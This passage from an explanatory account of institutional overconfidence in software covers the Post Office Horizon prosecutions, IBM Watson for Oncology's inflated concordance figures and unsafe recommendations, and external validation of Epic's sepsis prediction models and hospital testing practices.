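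Ordinary confidence in computers probably mattered at the start. Accounting was one of the oldest business uses of computers, and most people had rarely seen a bank's computer get a sum wrong. Some subpostmasters do steal, so a manager who saw a shortfall in 2001 could honestly suspect theft. The Law Commission, which had no product to defend, had made a similar assumption about computer errors.

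The contract then removed much of the Post Office's reason to check. When Horizon showed a false shortfall, the Post Office could collect the money from the subpostmaster, whereas a hospital that acts on a false alarm at least pays for the unnecessary treatment or staff time. An audit request might cost the Post Office hundreds of pounds and show that it was owed nothing.

After several years of prosecutions, the Post Office also had past convictions to defend. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, wrote an internal report that rejected the case for an independent review. He said a review would be meant to give others "the same confidence that we have", so he may have sincerely believed in Horizon. But he also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. If it seemed to doubt its own system, he wrote, it would have to stop all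 prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal might ask about people already in prison. He cited successful prosecutions as support for Horizon, although many of them had relied on its figures.

MacKenzie's "certainty trough" fits part of this history. Fujitsu's engineers wrote frankly about faults, the subpostmasters had doubts from experience, and the Post Office managers in between sounded the most certain. But the pattern depends on the people in the middle not knowing what the engineers know, and by 2015 the Post Office was better informed than that. One of its senior managers wrote in an internal log that it had failed "to be open and honest when issues arise".

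The clearest sign that the Post Office was protecting itself came in July 2016. Paula Vennells, the chief executive, read a blog post about the Dalmellington fault and asked for a report that answered its points in order. A colleague set up an urgent review, then told the staff involved to "stand down" later the same day. Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for cancelling the review. The Post Office had blacked out much of the email chain, and none of its witnesses explained the decision. In the same month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy paper that described its IT as "not fit for purpose", while its solicitors told the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of their shortfalls.

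## IBM Watson for Oncology, 2011 to 2022

In February 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It had to interpret clues in ordinary English and search a large store of text for the answers. The show's writers already knew the answer to every clue, but specialists often disagree about how to treat a cancer, and nobody can look up who was right.

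IBM and its partners presented medicine as the next step anyway. Two years after the quiz, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Artificial Intelligence Comes to Cancer Care* described Watson as "ready for a new challenge", which was to advise doctors at one of America's leading cancer hospitals. Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of medical fads, cites headlines such as "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson." MIT Technology Review reported that in 2013 IBM gave *Forbes* the impression that doctors would be using Watson with patients within months.

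The fullest account of what followed is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. By then IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. The company employed 7,000 people in its Watson health division and advertised Watson with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan. It had been selling Watson for Oncology for three years, at $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought.

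### How Watson chose a treatment

Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. They worked with IBM's engineers to decide which facts about a patient mattered and what Watson should recommend in each situation. When another hospital entered a patient's details, Watson showed recommended treatments in green, treatments to consider in orange and treatments it advised against in red. It also searched the medical literature, but only for articles to display beside a recommendation it had already made.

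The articles Watson cited did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a drug called a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had reached the nodes. Watson cited a study of patients with that kind of spread, and it could not explain why it had chosen the drug for a patient without it.

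STAT's reporters watched three cancer specialists and five engineers train the system on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed, when there were few options and little evidence for any of them. One doctor said it was hard to know whether a treatment belonged in green without evidence, but they had to pick a colour. In later sessions the team would add real cases from the hospital, from which Watson learned which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred but not which patients had lived longer.

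In IBM documents that STAT obtained in 2018, the company's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering were blamed for training Watson on a few hypothetical patients instead of real patient data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Invented cases can be a sensible way to teach a rule, but they are a poor way to find out where it fails, because the person who makes up the patient tends to leave out complications such as kidney disease or bleeding.

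Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, acknowledged that the system had his hospital's bias. He argued that long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely saw a particular cancer should be able to draw on it. A product sold as "what Memorial Sloan Kettering would do" might well have been useful. But an IBM sales representative said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, and the head of Watson Health said that the amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Some buyers misunderstood the product. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that asking Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

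### What buyers had to go on

IBM did not need to run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology in the United States or South Korea. As with other products in this history, the vendor was the main source of evidence. STAT found no independent study of whether the product worked. The research consisted of conference abstracts, and all but one came from a paying customer, listed IBM employees as authors, or both.

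Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, thought a trial unnecessary. He said that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes, and that giving doctors the best information was "a no-brainer". The comparison fails because the benefit of a parachute is obvious, since almost everyone who falls from an aeroplane without one dies. Cancer patients get treated with or without Watson, and if its advice raised or lowered survival by a few percentage points, no doctor could tell from memory. The South Korean investor Yoon Sup Choi said IBM had a commercial reason not to run a trial, because hospitals were already using the system and a disappointing result could only hurt the company.

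Most of the studies measured *concordance*, how often Watson's advice matched what a hospital's own doctors had recommended. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects figures from three countries.

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79.0% |
| Lung | 96.4% | 91% | 96.9% |
| Colon | 81.0% | 89% (with rectal) | – |
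| Rectal | 92.7% | 89% (with colon) | – |
| Stomach | – | 78% | – |

Doctors and Watson often disagreed for reasons that had little to do with medical skill. In China the main reason was cost. Thai doctors followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. In South Korea, researchers reported that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Such advice may have been defensible in New York, but it was not useful to these patients.

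### How 46% became 93%

The best-known figure for Watson's agreement with doctors is 93%, for breast cancer. It comes from *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), which compared Watson with the tumour board at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, a panel of specialists who discuss cases together. Several of the researchers worked for IBM. The board had assessed 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016, and Watson assessed the same cases in 2016.

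Enrico Coiera, who studies computing in medicine, criticized the result in *Journal Review* (2018), pointing out that the researchers counted a match if the board's choice appeared anywhere among Watson's green or orange treatments. They did not report how many treatments Watson typically listed, and a long enough list will contain almost any reasonable choice. In the first comparison, the board's choice was among the green treatments in 46% of cases and among the green or orange ones in 73%.

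The other 20 percentage points came from a second review. Treatments had changed since 2014, so the researchers asked the board to reconsider the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without showing it Watson's answers. That was a fair precaution, but the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed, so the second review could only raise the score. Even if treatments had not changed, the score would have risen if the board sometimes gave different answers to the same case. If the board had also changed its mind about a tenth of the roughly 466 cases that matched at first, the final figure would have been about 86%.

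IBM had already publicised an earlier version of the result. *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, written by a company doctor and published by IBM in December 2016, reported that Watson's agreement with doctors had risen from 73% to 90% on second review, and took this as proof that Watson had kept up with the science. Agreement was only 45% for metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. The company doctor wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" in these cases and that the treating doctors had made allowances for individual patients. IBM therefore counted agreement in Watson's favour without counting disagreement against it. Norden told Fierce Biotech that the study was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right, and also that the 90% figure validated the system as useful.

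### Why agreement is not better care

Suppose a hospital's doctors choose the best treatment for 80 patients in 100, and Watson makes the same choice as the doctors for 90 of the 100. Watson chooses the best treatment for 90 patients if it is right in all ten disagreements, but for only 70 if the doctors are right in all ten. Concordance is 90% in both cases. If *a* is the share of cases in which the two make the same choice, Watson's success rate can differ from the doctors' by at most 1 − *a*, and at 100% agreement Watson's advice changes no patient's treatment.

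In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) distinguish two reasons for handing a task to a machine. The machine may do the task better, which concordance cannot show, or it may do it about as well with less effort, to which high concordance is at least relevant. S. P. Somashekhar, the lead Indian researcher, had the second reason in mind. He told STAT that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for.

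This is the best argument for concordance studies, but it depends on knowing how serious the disagreements are. If Watson recommended a dangerous drug for one patient in 100, its concordance would fall by at most one percentage point. The argument also assumes that the user can spot the dangerous recommendation. Somashekhar and colleagues suggested that Watson might be especially helpful at hospitals with few breast cancer specialists, but they had tested it at a hospital with many, where trained cancer doctors entered the data by hand.

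UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients may well have been better off than if a generalist had guessed at their treatment. Watson probably had the most to offer there, but nobody at the hospital could check its individual recommendations.

Later research still mostly measured how closely Watson agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients to measure Watson's agreement with hospital teams. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also looked back at the prognosis of patients with stomach cancer. Retrospective comparisons of prognosis have the same weakness as the early studies of cervical cancer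 surgery, because doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is old or frail. At Manipal, agreement was lower in most of the older age groups.

### The audit at MD Anderson

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had a separate Watson project called the Oncology Expert Advisor. It was meant to read patients' records and the medical literature and give community doctors advice as good as that available at MD Anderson. The hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The plan initially covered one group of blood cancers, with five types of leukaemia added after eight months and lung cancer later.

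The university published its auditors' report on the spending in early 2017. The total was $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The trade magazine CIO reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC. Six of seven service agreements had no competitive bidding, and the auditors, quoted by Fierce Biotech, found fees "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval".

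As of September 2016, no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and MD Anderson had not piloted it anywhere else. IBM stopped supporting the pilot that month. IBM and the university agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use and prohibited its use in treatment. MD Anderson had also moved to a new medical records system, which was not connected to Watson.

The auditors reviewed contracts and procurement, and said they were giving no opinion on whether the technology worked. Lynda Chin, who had led the project until 2015, told Xconomy that it was a technical success (*UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). She said the hospital should have treated it as an experiment, not an IT purchase, and that research goals naturally shift. That is a fair account of research, but it doesn't explain how anyone was supposed to decide when to stop paying.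 Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president at the time and Chin's husband, said the project was on hold while MD Anderson prepared a better plan for commercialising it. He resigned soon afterwards.

Chin told STAT that doctors' notes were full of abbreviations, mistakes and private shorthand, and that teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". She also said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal which small groups responded to which drug. IBM had advertised abilities that depended on solving both problems. The money was wasted, or at least poorly controlled, but MD Anderson, unlike the hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology, did not use an unproven system on its patients.

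### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that a senior medical officer at Watson Health had presented the previous summer (KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*). The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had found while the company was promoting the product. In one example, Watson recommended that a patient with severe bleeding take a drug that can cause fatal bleeding (Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018)).

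The documents also recorded complaints from a doctor at the Florida hospital. "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision," the doctor told IBM executives, as quoted by The Daily Beast. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with hospitals buying the system partly for prestige. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, gave STAT a similar reason in more hopeful terms. He said AI was going to enter every field of medicine, so "why don't we just start early?"

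IBM replied that STAT had described an out-of-date version of Watson, according to HealthExec, which dated the incidents to 2016. The product had probably improved, since IBM kept revising it. But Somashekhar's team had also run Watson in 2016, so IBM's objection, if valid, applies equally to their 93% figure.

Nobody has shown that Watson's advice harmed a patient. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reported that no patients were harmed. A bad recommendation could do damage only if a doctor accepted it, and many doctors knew enough to reject one. But by IBM's count, Watson had helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients, and nobody had published a study that followed their outcomes. A patient who did worse on a second-best drug would have looked like any other patient whose cancer did not respond.

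### Hospitals that tested Watson and declined

Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, tried Watson before deciding whether to buy it. STAT reported that the hospital's doctors agreed with Watson's advice in only about 33% of cases, and that the hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who ran the centre that included the cancer department, said Watson relied too much on American studies and too little on large European and international ones. Researchers in the Netherlands told STAT that hospitals there had avoided Watson for a similar reason.

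The Danish test covered only 31 cases. The doctors fully agreed with Watson in about a third of them, found its advice acceptable in another third and thought it seriously flawed in the rest. Because the 33% counts only full agreement, the fairest Indian figure to compare it with is the 46% from the first comparison, not the 93%. With so few Danish cases, the gap between 33% and 46% could be due to chance. Doctors in Copenhagen and Bangalore may have seen Watson perform about equally well and drawn opposite conclusions.

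The Danish doctors seem to have done two things differently. They tested Watson before committing to it, when a bad result could still change the decision. They also examined why its recommendations differed from theirs, instead of just counting how often the two agreed. Low agreement alone would not have shown which side was right, because Watson's advice might have rested on evidence the doctors did not know. They looked at the studies behind the advice and found them unconvincing, which gave them a good reason to decline. They also had national guidelines to compare it with, and enough specialists to do the comparing, which UB Songdo did not.

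South Korea is a less clear example. Di Nucci and colleagues cite studies there that found about 40% agreement between Watson and doctors, and say that the hospitals involved did not adopt Watson. But one of those studies, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), looked back at 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center whose doctors had already consulted Watson about them. In 2017 Gil had a "Watson center" where patients sat with five doctors and saw Watson's advice on a large screen. Even if the hospital later gave Watson up, it did its testing after it had started using Watson with patients.

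Most hospitals never bought the product. STAT counted only a few dozen adopters worldwide in 2017, two of them in the United States, where the advertising was heaviest. Gartner's claim that most companies watch a technology at the peak of its hype without acting fits Watson quite well. IBM's fame helped it get many meetings but helped much less in closing sales, especially with hospitals that already had good cancer specialists.

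### Withdrawal and sale

IBM eventually stopped selling Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed the business Merative. The sale included data from Truven, which IBM had bought for $2.6 billion in 2016 to access 100 million patient records.

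## The Epic Sepsis Model and how US hospitals check their prediction software

In 2018 Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that sells electronic health records, released a prediction program that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic could offer the program to its customers inside software their staff already used all day, whereas IBM had to persuade hospitals to buy Watson one at a time.

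Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) reports that sepsis accounts for nearly a million hospital stays a year in the United States, and that 12.5% to 15% of the patients die in hospital. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes, so doctors can often be sure of the diagnosis only afterwards.

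### What the model computes

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It gives a weight to each of many facts in the patient's record, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines. It then adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure keeps a weight small unless the data strongly support a larger one. The program recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

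Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and kept its workings proprietary. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported the company's statement that customers had "complete transparency". Epic posted its own accuracy figures and information about the model's training on a website for customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Independent researchers therefore generally could not examine Epic's results unless they worked for a customer.

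Hospitals had reasons to want such a tool apart from any excitement about AI. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and one federal quality measure rewards early treatment. For a hospital under that pressure, a program that came with its records system was the easiest choice.

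### The Michigan test

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the test that made the model notorious, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The curve plots the model's sensitivity against its rate of false alarms at every possible threshold.

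Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. In Michigan it was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), which means that when a patient with sepsis was compared with one without it, the model gave the higher risk score to the patient without sepsis more than a third of the time.

The AUC doesn't measure how many alerts the staff will see, which depends on the threshold. Wong and colleagues used a threshold of 6, which is in Epic's recommended range. This table uses the published figures and counts each hospital stay once.

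| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. To see what that means for a nurse who receives an alert, let *π* be the share of patients with sepsis, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The share of alerts that are right is

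*π* × *Se* / [*π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*)].

With the Michigan figures, the numerator is 0.066 × 0.33, or about 0.022. The false alerts add 0.934 × 0.17, or about 0.159, to the denominator. The result is 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. They would have to examine 15 if they picked patients at random, so the alert provided some information. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be almost 98%, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 14 to one.

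Counting each stay once also makes the model look more useful than it is, because a score can stay above the threshold for hours. Staff who re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6 would need 109 examinations to find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

### Epic's objections

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. The company said a threshold of 6 might suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, but doctors and ward nurses should have a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms.

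That is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it does not explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. EHRIntelligence reported that a later study of five hospitals found this trade-off. At thresholds of 8 to 10, the model was better than simpler scores at avoiding alerts for patients without sepsis, but it missed more cases and warned later than two of those scores.

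The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. Wong and colleagues found this disappointing, since these patients were only 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic's better argument was its reply that these were the hard-to-recognise patients the model was meant to find.

The model flagged about 38 patients for each of the 183. If a nurse took ten minutes to examine each flagged patient once, it would take a little over six hours to find one whose treatment would otherwise be late. Many hospitals would accept that workload for a disease that kills so often. But the estimate assumes that staff examine the thirty-eighth patient as carefully as the first, that the alert arrives early enough to help, and that it doesn't keep reappearing for the same person. Hospitals call the effect of too many false alarms on staff "alert fatigue".

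The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which rely more on signs of infection and organ damage. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some sepsis. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but said in the University of Michigan's statement, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

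### Alerts that come after the doctor's suspicion

The dispute about timing mattered because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and the model issues an alert at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 2:00, the alert will count in a study as a correct warning given almost two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

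Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent performance came from such cases. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020 and calculated the results three times, each time with an earlier cutoff for the predictions they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
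| Until clinicians first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row looks excellent, but it includes scores calculated after sepsis had begun. According to Kamran and colleagues, other hospitals that reported strong results had also counted every score from a patient's stay. The last row is no better than chance. In about 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered something before the patient met the definition, so the last row covers most of the occasions when a warning could have given them new information.

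This test may be too strict, because a clinician can order a blood test without having recognised sepsis. When the researchers excluded only predictions made after antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55. Early prediction is also hard for any program, because the record contains so little. The researchers built a simple model of their own that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Part of Epic's bad result therefore reflects the difficulty of the task, but hospitals that bought the program for early warning would still not have received it.

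Two public emergency departments in Houston had similar results with live alerts. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits in 2023, when a warning box interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened a flagged patient's chart. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases had an alert in the six hours before they began, and 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had started.

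Such studies are biased in the doctors' favour. The Houston researchers counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would not be counted as a case, even if the model had flagged it. The formal onset time also may not match the time when good practice would call for treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read case histories and judged when treatment should begin.

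### The first version at other hospitals

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the published AUCs for the first version and got 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range. The pooled results cover more than 900,000 patients, but they come from few independent sources. Nine of the 11 sets of results come from a single study of one hospital network, and the other two are from the Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods at the same hospital.

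The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in the nine-hospital study. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals with the sickest patients had the most reason to want a warning but got the least reliable ones. Purchasers could not have learned this from an average or from Epic's three original sites.

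Epic's figures held up better for some models than for others, so a hospital could not rely on the vendor's name to tell which would perform as described. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care. The pooled AUC was 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own data. For a model that predicts death to help plan end-of-life care, the outside studies found an AUC of 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89.

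### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022, a year after the Michigan study. The new version used a large set of decision trees instead of the regression and adopted Sepsis-3, a standard definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. Each hospital could also adjust the model using data from its own past patients. These changes addressed several published criticisms, although Epic may have planned some of them anyway.

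*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. For each site, the table uses the threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases there.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
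| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The second version was clearly better. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. The second also had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the clinicians' first orders, a test the first version had failed badly in Michigan. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

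It would be wrong, though, to credit the new software with the whole difference between 0.92 and the 0.63 of 2021, because the two studies covered different patients. The 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study also included people who visited an emergency department and went home. At MetroHealth, the median visit lasted about five hours. Many of those patients were probably easy to rank below someone with sepsis, which would help to explain why even the old version reached 0.84 at one site.

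The table also shows why a hospital cannot rely on another hospital's results. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory but would have caught fewer in Michigan, where staff would have had to set it at 14 to catch the same share.

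Even these results exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because the model is unreliable that early without one. In Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model detected there from 60% to about 42%.

Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggested silencing further alerts for a patient for eight hours after the first. But Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a problem with this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the second version at three Boston-area hospitals in "silent" mode, so that it calculated scores but showed them to nobody.

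The model had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one when judged by one score per patient. That method takes the highest score just before sepsis in the patients who develop it, and ignores any earlier false alarms they had. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.53 with the eight-hour silence after each alert, probably because an early false alarm suppressed the later, correct one. These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. The four hospital systems in the larger study had done so, and their hour-by-hour results were better (0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours), so the adjustment may be worthwhile.

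By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. Outside testing seems to have improved the product, but many customers did not act on the results. The first outside test of the second version across several health systems again came late, in February 2026, when hundreds of hospitals were already relying on it. That study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died.

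### How many hospitals test their models

Since 2023 the American Hospital Association has asked hospitals whether they use prediction models and whether they have evaluated them on their own patients. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the first year's answers in January 2025. About 65% of hospitals used such models, and 61% of those had tested them locally for accuracy, according to MedTech Dive. So about a quarter of all hospitals used models without testing their accuracy locally. Only 44% of hospitals using models had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

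Testing then became more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Share of hospitals using models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitored all or most after launch | – | 58.1% |

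*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), gives higher figures for 2024. It counts hospitals that had evaluated any of their models. Healthcare Dive reported that, by this measure, 82% had tested for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias and 79% had monitored a model after launch. The gap means that some hospitals test one model but not others.

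All these figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. The hospital's chief information officer usually answers the survey, and may be responsible for the models. A yes could mean a silent trial like the one in Boston or a quick look at some results months after launch, and it doesn't show whether the hospital changed anything when a model did badly. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model is unlikely to have examined it closely.

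Local testing was less common at hospitals with low operating margins and at those outside a larger health system. It was also less common for models from the records vendor than for models the hospital had built itself, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In 2024, half of "critical access" hospitals, which are small, rural and mostly far from any other hospital, used prediction models, compared with 80% of other hospitals.

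### Cost, staff and hype

In the surveys, large health systems and hospitals with high margins adopt more models and also test more of them. This suggests that money and staff affect testing more than enthusiasm does, since one would expect the keenest adopters to test least if enthusiasm were the main reason for skipping tests. Nong's team listed cost, lack of technical capacity, lack of financial incentives and a belief that testing isn't required among the likely reasons for not testing. They also listed underestimating the possible harm, the only one of these five reasons that resembles the effect of hype.

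Testing a sepsis model locally takes skilled work. Someone has to extract the scores, decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and separate warnings from alerts that merely followed a doctor's order. Habib and colleagues urged health systems to employ data scientists for this. A federal rule issued in 2024 required vendors to give customers information for evaluating AI tools, but this helps only hospitals that have someone who can use the information.

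Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 6% of them has 300 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% to within about five percentage points. A hospital with 500 admissions has 30 cases, and the margin is about 17 points. A large hospital can therefore test a sepsis model on its own within a year, which no single clinic could do for mammography software. A small hospital would need to pool its data with others, or at least see results from similar hospitals.

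By 2025, the excitement was about generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes, more than prediction software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI that year, about the same as before, while the share using generative AI had more than doubled to 77%. Hospitals with Epic's records system were about 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals with another vendor's, after adjustment for size, wealth and other characteristics. This fits the idea that convenience and an existing supplier drive adoption, although hospitals that choose Epic may differ in ways not measured in the survey.

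Hype may still have contributed to the trust that hospitals placed in untested figures. Hospitals were less likely to test vendor-supplied models, which fits MacKenzie's idea that people who use a technology without building it are surer of it than its makers. But hospitals that build their own models also employ people who can test them, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from confidence in the model and how much from the ability to test it. To find out, researchers would have to ask hospitals with similar staff and budgets what they had expected of the model before they switched it on.

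## AI-written text in courts, consultancies and public bodies, 2023 to 2026

Like hospitals, lawyers, consultants and police staff took up generative AI, usually as a chatbot built on a large language model. Many of a chatbot's false claims are far easier to check than a sepsis alert, because anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a court case exists or whether two football clubs have ever played each other.

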